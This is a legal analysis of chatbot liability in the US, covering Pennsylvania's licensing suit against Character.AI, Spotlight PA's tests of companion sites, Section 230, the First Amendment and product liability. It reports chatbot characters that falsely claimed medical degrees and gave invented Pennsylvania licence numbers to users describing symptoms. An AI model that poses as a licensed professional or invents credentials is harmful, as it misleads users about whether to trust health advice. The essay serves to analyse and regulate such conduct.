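A site that lets Dr Lane claim an Ohio licence may also be breaking medical licensing laws. US states make it illegal to practise medicine without a licence, and they commonly also prohibit holding oneself out as a doctor without one. A medical board can enforce these laws without proving that anyone bought something or lost money, but it must show that the company, and not just a character on its site, did what the law prohibits.

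### Practising and holding out

Practising means doing a professional's work, such as diagnosing an illness or prescribing a treatment. Holding out means claiming a professional's status. A wellness coach who tells a client to stop taking insulin may be practising medicine, even if the coach admits having no licence. Someone who hangs a forged medical diploma in an office but never sees a patient is only holding out.

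Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act prohibits both. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which began the state's case against Character.AI, lists four things that only a medical doctor may do:

1. practise medicine and surgery
2. purport to practise them
3. hold forth as authorised to practise them by using a title, such as "physician" or "doctor of medicine"
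4. hold forth as authorised to practise them in any other way.

Unlicensed practice is hard to prove, partly because the legal definitions are so broad that nobody applies them literally. The law firm Cooley notes that Pennsylvania defines medicine as the "art and science" that aims to cure disease and preserve health, a definition that would cover writing a diet book. A court therefore has to find a narrower meaning, such as applying medical judgement to a particular person's condition, and the two sides can argue at length about whether that happened.

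Holding out, or claiming a licence one does not have, is easier to prove than unlicensed practice. The board needs a record of the claim and a search of its register showing no such licence. Cooley considers this a low bar, since a company can break the statute by claiming credentials without delivering any clinical care.

The Pennsylvania board doesn't need an injured patient for either offence. When it seeks an injunction under the Act, "it shall not be necessary to show that any person is individually injured", and a court that finds unlawful practice "shall" order it to stop. A healthy state investigator with a free account can therefore supply all the evidence that a licensing case needs. The FTC, by contrast, must prove actual or likely substantial injury to win an unfairness case.

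### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

In February 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State, which licenses the state's professionals, set up a task force to look for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. The task force had 12 staff and had received 18 public complaints by May, according to *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026). On 1 May the State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in the state's Commonwealth Court.

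According to the petition, an investigator in Harrisburg opened an account and searched the site for "psychiatry", which returned a large number of characters. He picked one called Emilie, whose listing read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by 17 April. That figure doesn't show how many users there were or how many of them asked about a licence.

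The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if the assessment could show whether medication would help, Emilie replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." The character then claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and registration in the United Kingdom.

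He then asked about Pennsylvania. Emilie claimed to be licensed there too, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave a licence number, PS306189, which is not valid for practising medicine in the state.

The offer of an assessment is evidence of practising, and the licence number is evidence of holding out. The Board relies mostly on the evidence of holding out. In its legal argument, it cites the title of psychiatrist and the false number, and it never argues that mentioning depression amounted to a diagnosis. It asks for an order that the company "cease and desist from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery", but not for a fine or damages.

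Levy (2026), in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*, reports that Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit but pointed to its notices about fiction and professional advice. Cooley adds that the company describes the characters as user-created and meant for entertainment and role-play.

### Whether the company held itself out

The statute applies to a "person". A language model isn't one, but the Board's case doesn't require it to be, because the Board sued the corporation, and Pennsylvania law generally counts corporations as persons. Similarly, a clinic can break the law by displaying an automatic sign reading "Doctor on duty", even though the sign doesn't understand anything.

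It is less clear whether a violation requires that the company knew what Emilie would claim. None of the four prohibitions mentions intent. But according to the petition, users have created more than 18 million characters, and a judge may hesitate to find that a company held itself out through a sentence that nobody there wrote or expected. This question matters less for an injunction than for a fine, because an injunction governs future conduct and the company now knows what its characters can claim.

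Character.AI's better argument is that a user created Emilie. The Board neither identified nor sued that user. Athni, in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*, says the new legal question in the case is whether a developer is liable under licensing law for what a user-created chatbot says. The Board answers it in two slightly different ways. In one paragraph, it accuses the company of practising medicine by "allowing" a character to hold itself out. In another, it says the company does so itself "through the use of" its AI system.

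A landlord who rents an office to a fake doctor allows the fraud, but it would be odd to say that the landlord practises medicine. The Board therefore needs the second version of its argument, and the way the product works gives that version some support. Somebody wrote "Doctor of psychiatry", but the company's model generated the conversation, apparently including the licence number. If the character's author had put that number in the description, Character.AI could more plausibly say that it only passed on a user's lie. The company may also have defences under Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech, which are separate from whether it broke the licensing statute.

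The company's other main argument is that Emilie was a fictional character. The statute has to allow for context, or it would prohibit actors from playing doctors. Actors who say "I'm a doctor" on television are not holding themselves out as doctors, because the audience knows they are acting. Emilie's listing even helps the company, since "You are her patient" reads like an instruction for role-play. The investigator had also created his own character for the chat, so a judge could conclude that both sides were playing a part.

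Unlike a television audience, a chatbot's users can describe their own symptoms and get an answer. The investigator asked whether Emilie was licensed in his home state, as a cautious patient would to check whether a doctor was real. The reply began "and yes… I actually am licensed in PA". As in the Kentucky case, the company must persuade the court that ordinary users would trust the standing notice over the character's own answer.

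Cooley warns that a disclaimer may count against a company as evidence that it knew the law. This seems a weak reason to remove the disclaimer. Telling users not to rely on characters for professional advice shows that a company foresaw the problem, but a company with millions of characters and no warning would look worse.

The Board's case is strongest on the false licence number and weakest on the bare title. A court could order Character.AI to stop its characters from claiming to hold a real licence without preventing people from writing stories about psychiatrists. The order that the Board requested does not specify whether Emilie could stay on the site as a "Doctor of psychiatry" who admits, when asked, to being made up. The company would need to know, because blocking claims about licences is a much smaller job than reviewing every fictional doctor on the site.

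### Spotlight PA's test of other sites

In June 2026 the news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the state's experiment on ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose a ready-made doctor character, or wrote a description to create one where necessary, then listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

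The five results are not equally serious. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" was already on the site, with more than 37,000 "connectors". It suggested that the symptoms could come from depression, claimed five years in practice and gave its licence number as "12345". This is similar to the Emilie case, although few people would believe the licence number.

On Replika, where users create their own characters, the chatbot first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. The reporter had set up the false claim and was the only person who read it, so it is hard to see whom Replika deceived. A board could still argue that the statute doesn't require anyone to be deceived, but this would be a poor case for testing that argument.

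Three widely used chatbots did not claim a licence in one reporter's test, so a company will struggle to argue that such claims are an unavoidable side effect of the technology. Companion sites can fairly reply that they designed their characters to stay in role, which general assistants mostly don't have to do. But a character could refuse to confirm a licence and otherwise stay in role. The test can't show how often real users ask for a licence number.

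Kindroid told White that when a user sets up a character as a physician and asks for a licence number, the model invents one that suits the role, "the same way it would invent a fictional case citation". This is a reasonable account of how language models work, and it suggests that nobody at Kindroid meant to deceive anyone. But Kindroid also concedes here that its own model produces the false number, and a state could quote that statement to prove who had produced the claim.

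Replika said it had never offered itself as a "medical triage service". It also said it had "taken measures", which it did not describe, to address valid concerns raised by the suit against Character.AI. If that is right, Pennsylvania's petition had some effect on a competitor within weeks, before any judge had ruled on it.

### The bankruptcy and the sale of the platform

There were no reports of a ruling on Pennsylvania's petition by early December 2026, so the case remains a filed complaint, the lowest level of success. Character Technologies' bankruptcy now complicates the case. The company filed in Delaware on 12 October, citing high costs and potential litigation liabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

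Pennsylvania is better placed than most claimants to continue its case during a bankruptcy. The exception that lets states keep enforcing their laws applies most clearly when a state wants conduct to stop and is not asking for money, and the Board is asking only for the conduct to stop.

An order against the old company may soon be worth little, though. In December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its brand, apps and AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer was incorporated only on 13 November, and Character.AI identified its backer, the investment firm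 Octave Advisors, after the judge made disclosure a condition (Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026).

The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. The platform will keep running. If the Emilie character is still on it in January, it will belong to the buyer, which Pennsylvania has not sued.

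Smirks and Pangs has tried to limit the liabilities and obligations it takes on. It signed a contract on 16 November, when its offer was $10 million. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that this contract required a court order finding the buyer not liable for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before the sale closes. The order also could not impose any obligation the buyer had not accepted. The price rose at the auction, and the other terms may have changed too.

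If the court approves wording like this, the new owner will not be responsible for what Emilie told the investigator, though it would still be responsible for what its characters tell people after the sale. The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, which protects a buyer from the seller's old debts but does not ordinarily let it break state law in future. Pennsylvania could ask Emilie the same questions after the sale and sue the new owner if the answers were the same.

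The states have also tried to deal with the problem through the sale. The notice that 40 attorneys general filed in the bankruptcy court on 14 October also listed conditions for any buyer, one of which was to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys. Several states had been investigating the company since 2024 and, according to the notice, had found possible violations involving chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. They had tried and failed to agree terms with the company before it filed for bankruptcy.

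That condition would achieve more than Pennsylvania's petition, because it covers other professions and would apply from the new owner's first day. The states had not secured it by November. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the template contract the company offered to bidders contained none of the states' nine conditions. The version that Smirks and Pangs signed did not commit the buyer to safety rules after closing. Character.AI's announcement says the buyer is committed to high safety standards, but a state would find that harder to enforce than a court order.

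Nobody would have to pay in Pennsylvania's case, because the Board is not seeking money. People and states that are seeking money will mostly have to rely on the proceeds of the sale. Disney has separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for some of the company's legal claims. The two bids total more than $52 million, but some of that is not cash, and bankruptcy costs and other creditors' claims will reduce what is left.

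Kentucky might also be able to collect from the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, whom its Attorney General sued along with the company. A company's bankruptcy does not automatically protect its founders, but the state would have to prove that each of them was personally responsible.

### SmileDirectClub's dentists

SmileDirectClub, an American company that sold plastic teeth aligners by post, had a stronger claim to be an intermediary than Character.AI does. Customers took a mould of their teeth at home or had them scanned in one of the company's shops, and a licensed dentist or orthodontist reviewed the case remotely. The company said it supported those dentists with marketing, software and other services and did not practise dentistry itself. Telehealth firms set up similar management companies to comply with the corporate practice of medicine rule.

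The dental boards that opposed SmileDirectClub focused on how it scanned customers' teeth, so the disputes were about practising dentistry rather than claiming to be a dentist. In 2018 Georgia's board adopted a rule that, in effect, required a dentist to be in the building when an assistant scanned a customer's teeth for aligners. SmileDirectClub sued the board's members under antitrust law, arguing that the rule protected dentists from a cheaper competitor. The trial judge let the claim proceed, and in *SmileDirectClub v. Battle* (2021) a federal appeals court held that the board members could not appeal yet. In California, where the board had investigated the company, another federal appeals court revived a similar antitrust claim in 2022.

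Alabama's dental board told SmileDirectClub to stop taking scans without a dentist on site. In 2021 the FTC accused the board of unreasonably excluding lower-cost competitors, and the board settled by agreeing to drop the requirement.

These cases turned into arguments about the boards' motives, and the rulings did not decide whether SmileDirectClub practised dentistry. The boards were vulnerable because practising dentists ran them. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a board's campaign against teeth-whitening shops. The US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people who work in the profession can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises it.

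Pennsylvania's medical board has taken less of a risk with Character.AI, because it asked a judge for an order instead of issuing one itself, and its main evidence is a false licence number. SmileDirectClub could argue that scanning teeth without a dentist present was a cheaper way to deliver a real service, but that argument is hard to make for inventing a licence.

The attorney general of the District of Columbia avoided the question of who practised dentistry by suing SmileDirectClub in 2022 under the District's consumer protection law. The office alleged that the company had made some customers sign non-disclosure agreements before they could get a refund, which kept them from posting bad reviews or reporting problems to regulators. In 2023 the company settled, agreeing to release more than 17,000 customers from the agreements and to pay $500,000. The settlement allowed unhappy customers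 to complain to the dental boards, but it did not establish who was responsible for their treatment.

SmileDirectClub filed for bankruptcy in September 2023 and closed that December, leaving people in the middle of treatment and telling customers on payment plans to keep paying. Its customers could at least look for the licensed dentist who had approved their aligners, whereas Emilie's users have no licensed professional to look for.

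### The suits accusing OpenAI of practising medicine

Scott Winters, the former pastor who sued OpenAI over a pulmonary embolism, also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. His lawsuit, filed in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Winters argues that ChatGPT went beyond providing information, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Law360 reported that he also alleges ChatGPT's advice often came with spiritual guidance. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

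In a second suit, a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on his treatment, and that this led to a mental health crisis, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Both cases are filed complaints, with no reported ruling on the licensing claims.

The strengths and weaknesses of Winters's claims are almost the reverse of Pennsylvania's. OpenAI cannot blame a user for writing a character, because Winters was using the company's own assistant. But the reported allegations concern advice, not a false licence, so he has to prove the offence that is harder to establish. OpenAI's reply about what ChatGPT is for would help it against a claim of holding out, but it doesn't settle whether a particular conversation amounted to a diagnosis.

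As a rough guide for companies, Cooley suggests that generic tips on managing stress are safe, while a chatbot that asks about symptoms, offers a diagnosis or recommends a course of treatment is at risk. ChatGPT can easily do these things, since a user who describes a swollen leg wants an answer about that leg. But a friend, a pharmacist or a worried parent on an internet forum can do the same, and licensing boards don't usually pursue them, so a court will need a reason to treat OpenAI differently. It might point to the scale of the service or to the company charging for it, but neither is part of the ordinary meaning of "diagnose".

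Winters is also a private claimant, and licensing statutes are mainly for boards and prosecutors to enforce. To get damages, he would normally have to use the violation to support another claim, such as negligence, and connect the violation to his injury. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor, and New York's highest court held that his lack of a licence was not in itself evidence of negligence. She had to show that he had treated her without proper skill. New York later changed this rule by statute, and the decision doesn't bind California, but its reasoning is a problem for Winters because a licensed doctor could have given him the same bad advice. He alleges that the advice itself hurt him, and he can sue over it without proving that OpenAI practised medicine.

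### Whom licensing protects

Critics of licensing argue that it often protects the people who already hold licences. The Pennsylvania Medical Society's *PAMED Supports Commonwealth Lawsuit to Protect Patients from Misleading AI Medical Bots* (2026) praised the suit against Character.AI. Doctors have good professional reasons to oppose fake doctors, but they may also lose business to free medical answers, and an endorsement doesn't show which matters more. The critics have better evidence in the FTC's case against Alabama's dental board, which the agency charged with shutting out cheaper rivals.

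Licensing can also keep useful information from people who can't afford a doctor or would have to wait weeks to see one. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, co-authored a study in which doctors judged that common language models gave an accurate diagnosis about 76% of the time. She told White that the error rate was more than double that of an average physician. For someone whose alternative is a search engine or no help at all, the models might still be an improvement, although they could also persuade a seriously ill person to stay at home.

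Doctronic markets itself as an AI doctor but states in its disclaimers that it is unlicensed and does not practise medicine. In January 2026 Utah partnered with the company to automate routine prescription renewals. Athni reported that the state's medical licensing board objected that each refill requires clinical judgement, for example about side effects, and recommended suspending the programme pending a review. A refill gives a doctor a chance to notice that a drug is harming someone, though a critic could see the board as defending paid work that software can do. Data on what happened to patients whose prescriptions Doctronic renewed would help to decide between these views in a way that the "AI doctor" label and the disclaimer do not.

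The best reply to the critics is that a ban on holding out as licensed takes away very little information. If Emilie could not claim a Pennsylvania licence, a user could still ask whether constant tiredness might be a sign of depression and get the same answer, without a false reason to trust it. A company with a good medical chatbot could still publish its test results, which would be more informative to patients than an invented licence number.

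This reply doesn't work as well for claims of unlicensed practice. If a court held that ChatGPT practises medicine whenever it discusses a user's own symptoms, OpenAI would have a strong reason to refuse such questions, including those where a correct answer would send someone to hospital in time. The licensing offence is the same whether the advice was good or bad. A negligence claim would at least require Winters to show that ChatGPT's advice was careless and delayed his treatment.

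## Legal protection for hosting and for speech

Even if a court decided that ChatGPT practised medicine when it advised Scott Winters, or that Emilie's false licence number broke Pennsylvania law, OpenAI or Character.AI could still raise two defences. Section 230, the 1996 federal statute on online services, protects a company that hosts other people's words. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from the government, including from damages that a court awards. Either defence could give a company that says it is only a platform something close to immunity.

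### What a company must show under Section 230

Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York ruling about Prodigy, an online service with a message board. The court held that Prodigy had become a publisher by deleting some distasteful posts, so it could be liable for its users' defamatory ones. Under that rule, a company would have been safer if it never removed posts.

A company that relies on the statute must show three things:

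1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service, a term that includes most websites and apps.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Somebody else provided that information.

Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, so it can defeat claims by attorneys general and licensing boards as well as by injured users. It does not protect a company's own statements. Hims & Hers wrote its own advertisements and designed its payment screen, so it can't say that someone else provided the information the FTC calls deceptive.

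With chatbots, the dispute is mostly about whether someone else provided the information. The statute defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it, so the same sentence can have more than one provider, and a company doesn't win merely by proving that a user contributed something.

### Accusearch and the phone records

From February 2003 to January 2006, the website Abika.com sold records of other people's phone calls. A customer placed an order with the site's operator, Accusearch, which passed it to an outside researcher. The researcher obtained the records and sent them to Accusearch, which emailed them to the customer. Phone companies generally could not release such records without the subscriber's consent, so somebody almost always had to break the law or commit fraud or theft to get them.

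Accusearch called itself "an intermediary" and required its researchers to promise to obey the law. Customers never dealt with the researchers, and could learn of their involvement only from boilerplate on the website and in emails. The FTC sued Accusearch for an unfair practice and won, and the trial court ordered the company to give up almost $200,000 in profits. On appeal, Accusearch argued that Section 230 protected it because phone companies and researchers had supplied the records.

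The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc* (2009). The court held that "developing" information includes exposing it to view. Because this meaning is so broad, it read the word "responsible" more narrowly. A neutral conduit is not responsible for what passes through it, just as the builder of a highway is not responsible when a bank robber escapes on it. A company becomes responsible if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content". Accusearch had invited orders for confidential records and paid people to get them, knowing that they used fraud or other illegal means.

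The judges drew on a 2008 ruling about Roommates.com, which required users to state discriminatory preferences about whom they would live with. That court held that a website loses its protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality", which lawyers now call the material contribution test. In 2003, a dating site passed a similar test after someone used its menus to create a fake, sexually suggestive profile of an actress, because the menus did nothing to make the profile more defamatory.

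America Online had also kept its protection after publishing inaccurate stock prices from an outside supplier, because it had not asked for the errors. AI companies can similarly argue that they don't ask their models for bad medical advice. But unlike America Online's stock prices, a chatbot's answers don't come from an outside supplier.

One of the three judges, Timothy Tymkovich, would have ruled against Accusearch on a different ground. He thought the FTC had sued the company over its conduct, so the claim did not treat it as a publisher. His colleagues were not persuaded, because Accusearch would not have broken the law if it had not published the records. If other courts adopted his view, a regulator could bring an unfairness claim over a chatbot without having to prove who wrote its replies.

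The law professor Eric Goldman has long criticised rulings that narrow Section 230. *Roommates.com Infects the Tenth Circuit*, a post on his blog, warned that the *Accusearch* majority's loose language could remove protection from online retailers who resell other people's material. But it placed Accusearch itself at the edge of what Section 230 covers, because the company sold illicit goods.

### From a therapist directory to a chatbot's answer

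The material contribution test is fairly clear for older kinds of website. Suppose a directory lets therapists write their own profiles, and one of them falsely claims a licence. Section 230 should protect the directory from a lawsuit over the profile, because the therapist provided the false information and the directory's search box or "years of experience" field did nothing to encourage the lie. It would not protect the directory if it added a "licence verified" badge without checking, because the badge is the directory's own statement. The same applies when BetterHelp tells users that it screens its therapists.

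Section 230 applies most clearly to users' posts. If someone on a health forum tells strangers to stop taking lithium, the forum is hosting a user's words, as Prodigy did, and Congress passed the statute to protect that. The same reasoning should cover text that a user writes for a companion character. Section 230 is therefore a stronger defence against Pennsylvania's argument about Emilie's title, which apparently came from a user, than against its argument about the false licence number.

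The character's replies are a different matter. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised allegations that a custom character relies mainly on the company's programming and training data. If the licence number was not in the description, no user provided it. Character.AI's best argument is that its model is a neutral tool, like the dating site's menus, because it will play a pirate or a queen as readily as a doctor. But the impostor on the dating site chose every answer in the fake profile, while a character's author never sees most of what the model writes. Even if the author had put the lie in the description, a court might hold both the author and the company responsible, since the statute allows for more than one provider.

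A plain chatbot answer is the hardest to fit within Section 230. When a user describes a swollen leg and ChatGPT replies, the user has provided only the question. OpenAI would have to argue that the "other" provider is whoever wrote the web pages or training text behind the answer. That is plausible if the chatbot accurately quotes a hospital's website, but much less so if it combines several sources into advice about this user's leg, because no website author gave that advice.

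### Bouck v. Meta

The closest ruling so far concerns advertising. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026), investors said they had clicked on Facebook and Instagram advertisements in which well-known business figures, such as Kevin O'Leary of *Shark Tank*, appeared to promote investments. The advertisements were part of a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters persuade people to buy a cheap stock, then sell their own shares as the price rises. The investors alleged that the fraudsters had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text and images for an advertiser's message.

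In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta* under Section 230. He accepted that Meta's AI tool would not have produced the false claims without the fraudsters' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, offers one reading of the decision, that Section 230 does not cover new material from a model but may still cover text the model copies word for word.

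On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a related case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, brought by two financial advisers whose faces had appeared in similar advertisements. They had argued that Meta's algorithms spread the fraud. Seeborg held that the algorithms were "content neutral on their own" and that Section 230 therefore protected Meta. If other courts make the same distinction, an AI companion site could recommend a user-made chatbot that poses as a psychiatrist to thousands of people and keep its protection for the recommendation, but not for the model's replies. The advisers have since amended their complaint, and Meta has again asked Seeborg to dismiss it, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026).

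Seeborg also rejected Meta's explanation in *Bouck* that software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. He wrote that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not "claim it had no idea what was going on". The post on Eric Goldman's blog calls this reasoning superficial, because the judge never examined when a company knows what its software has processed. The reasoning should still worry companion companies, because their software handles millions of conversations that no employee reads.

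The investors' success lasted less than three months. A federal statute bars many state-law class actions over false statements that led people to buy securities. In June, Meta argued that if it had helped write the advertisements, the case was now about its own false statements, which the statute covers. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case, and in July another judge in the same court dismissed two similar ones.

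Before the June ruling, the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter wrote that *Bouck* could make it easier to sue companies that offer generative tools to advertisers. It still might, because the dismissal did not reverse the reasoning on Section 230, and a patient's lawsuit over medical advice would not involve buying securities. But *Bouck* is one trial judge's decision on a motion to dismiss, and nobody has proved that Meta's tool wrote the false claims.

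### What the court decided in Garcia

In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the defendants' main arguments, as Judge Anne Conway described them, were that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was not a product. Conway rejected those arguments at that stage of the case in a May 2025 order. The 49-page order never mentions Section 230, so it does not establish that a chatbot company loses under that statute.

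Character Technologies argued that its users have a free-speech right to receive what its characters write, and that the lawsuit threatened that right. Conway let the company make this argument on its users' behalf. She compared the company to a beer seller who, in a 1976 Supreme Court case, was allowed to defend the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer.

The company still had to show that the characters' output was speech. It compared the characters to people on social media and to computer-controlled figures in video games, which are protected by the First Amendment. Conway replied that it had not explained how they were alike. Speech expresses something, and she doubted that a language model's output does. She cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts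 and lets the tool determine which posts are hateful. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project made Conway's ruling sound more final than it was in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), which announced that the outputs "are not protected speech". Conway had left that question for later, and the parties settled before she or an appeal court could answer it.

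Critics thought Conway had already made a mistake. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the ruling unfortunate. FIRE, a free-speech group, wanted an early appeal because first decisions about a new technology can become accepted defaults for decades. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, argued that words strung together are speech by definition and that the reasonable question for Conway was who was speaking.

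The critics are probably right on this point. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, people would immediately see a free-speech problem, even if they couldn't say whether the speaker was the company, the user or nobody. But a ruling that a chatbot produces speech would not be enough to protect the company, because the First Amendment does not protect all speech, and a fraudster's sales pitch is one example.

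### Chiles v. Salazar

The Supreme Court has since strengthened the argument that talk between a professional and a client is protected speech. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who only talks to her clients. A 2019 state law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them support a minor who was exploring an identity or going through a gender transition. Counsellors who broke the law could be fined, put on probation or stripped of their licence.

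The lower courts treated therapy as professional conduct that happens to involve words, so they asked only whether the law was a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices held that this test was too weak. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles's words do not become conduct just because the state calls them a treatment. Colorado had also allowed one side of an argument and banned the other, which is viewpoint discrimination that the Constitution almost never permits. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test.

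Professional advice is therefore protected speech in most circumstances, but the majority still allows several kinds of regulation. States can punish fraud, require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, and regulate conduct even if this incidentally affects speech. For example, a surgeon has to explain the risks of an operation because operating without consent would be an assault. Gorsuch also distinguished malpractice claims, because patients have to prove enough to leave room for protected speech. A telehealth seller would gain little from the ruling, since prescribing a drug and charging a card are both conduct.

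Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote separately that a law restricting what counsellors talk about without favouring one side would raise "a different and more difficult question". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that states have always regulated medical treatment and that treatment delivered in words is still treatment. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* shares her concern for the children whom the Colorado law protected. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) expects the decision to affect other laws on medical practice.

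### Rules for chatbot therapy after Chiles

*Chiles* concerned a human counsellor, so any application to chatbots is a prediction. If courts treat a chatbot's replies as speech, *Chiles* would affect some rules much more than others.

| Rule | Nearest category in *Chiles* | Likely difficulty for the state |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot may not claim a licence it lacks | Fraud; rules on qualifications | Leaving room for fiction |
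| A chatbot must disclose that it is software | Factual disclosure | Keeping the notice factual and uncontroversial |
| A company pays for careless advice that injures someone | Malpractice | Proving carelessness and injury |
| A chatbot may not provide therapy | Restriction on content that takes no side | Strict review is the general rule, though Kagan might relax it |
| A chatbot may give only one side's advice on a disputed question | Viewpoint discrimination | The rule will almost certainly fail |

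The ban on falsely claiming a licence is somewhat open to a First Amendment challenge. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about receiving a military medal, the Supreme Court declined to hold that all false statements are unprotected. A state's case would therefore be weaker if the character had claimed the licence in what was obviously a story.

It is hardest to predict how courts would rule on a complete ban on chatbot therapy. The state could argue that it is only deciding who may practise, as licensing laws always have. *Chiles* gives that argument some support, because Gorsuch distinguished rules about a professional's qualifications from rules about opinions. But he also wrote that the first state bill to license counsellors dates only from 1976, which is too recent to show a long tradition. Colorado had also admitted that an unlicensed life coach could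 lawfully give the advice it forbade Chiles to give. A company could argue that software should have as much freedom as a life coach. The state could answer that a life coach has First Amendment rights and a chatbot does not, but that would not settle whether the ban violates users' right to listen.

*Chiles* gives Winters another reason to prefer a negligence claim to an unlicensed-practice claim. OpenAI can answer the unlicensed-practice claim by arguing that he wants to punish it for speech, but a negligence claim resembles the malpractice suits that Gorsuch distinguished.

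### Whose words are they?

The two defences are in tension because a company that invokes Section 230 argues that somebody else provided the information, but when it claims its own right to speak, it argues that the words express something it chose to communicate.

A social media company can claim legal protection both as a host and as a speaker without contradicting itself. Its users write the posts, and it decides which ones to display, much as a newspaper chooses which letters to print. The Supreme Court recognised in 2024 that selecting and arranging other people's speech can itself be expressive. A chatbot company can't separate the two roles as easily, because its model writes the replies it delivers.

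Character Technologies avoided the problem in *Garcia* by relying on its users' right to listen. According to the post on Eric Goldman's blog, this let the company avoid saying whether it was the publisher, which it might want to deny in a later defamation case. But the company also gave up some of its strongest free-speech arguments, and Conway had to consider listeners' rights when there was no obvious speaker.

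Courts generally let a defendant plead inconsistent defences, so a company could claim protection for both hosting and speech, but evidence for one defence could undermine the other. If Character.AI's engineers testified that they had carefully shaped how its characters talk, their testimony would help show that the output expresses the company's choices. It would also help a claimant prove that the company was responsible, at least "in part", for creating that output.

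## Defective products and intended medical use

Section 230 and the First Amendment both depend on whose words a chatbot produces. Product liability and medical device law instead treat the chatbot as something a company made and released. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, and device law covers products with a medical purpose. Neither requires the company to be anyone's doctor or therapist, so the usual disclaimers of those roles have little force. Companies argue instead that the app is neither a product nor a medical device.

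### What makes a product defective

In most US states, strict liability allows someone injured by a defective product to recover damages from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. The injured person still has to show that the thing was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

The standard definition of a product is a tangible object that a business distributes for use or consumption, such as a chair or a water heater. A product has a design defect if the plan for it is unsafe, so that every copy has the same fault. Some courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and others ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. For a companion app, the safer design might include an age check, or characters that drop their role when a user mentions suicide.

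The maker of a well-designed product can still face a claim for failure to warn if it knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell people about it. A disclaimer helps against this claim only if it covers the danger that caused the injury. Character.AI's notice about fiction, for example, does not warn parents that a child could become dependent on a character.

Although unread small print usually hurts the company in an FTC case, it can weaken a claimant's case for failure to warn. Under Florida law, someone who never read a product's warning can't show that a fault in that warning caused the injury.

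### Separating the app from the ideas in it

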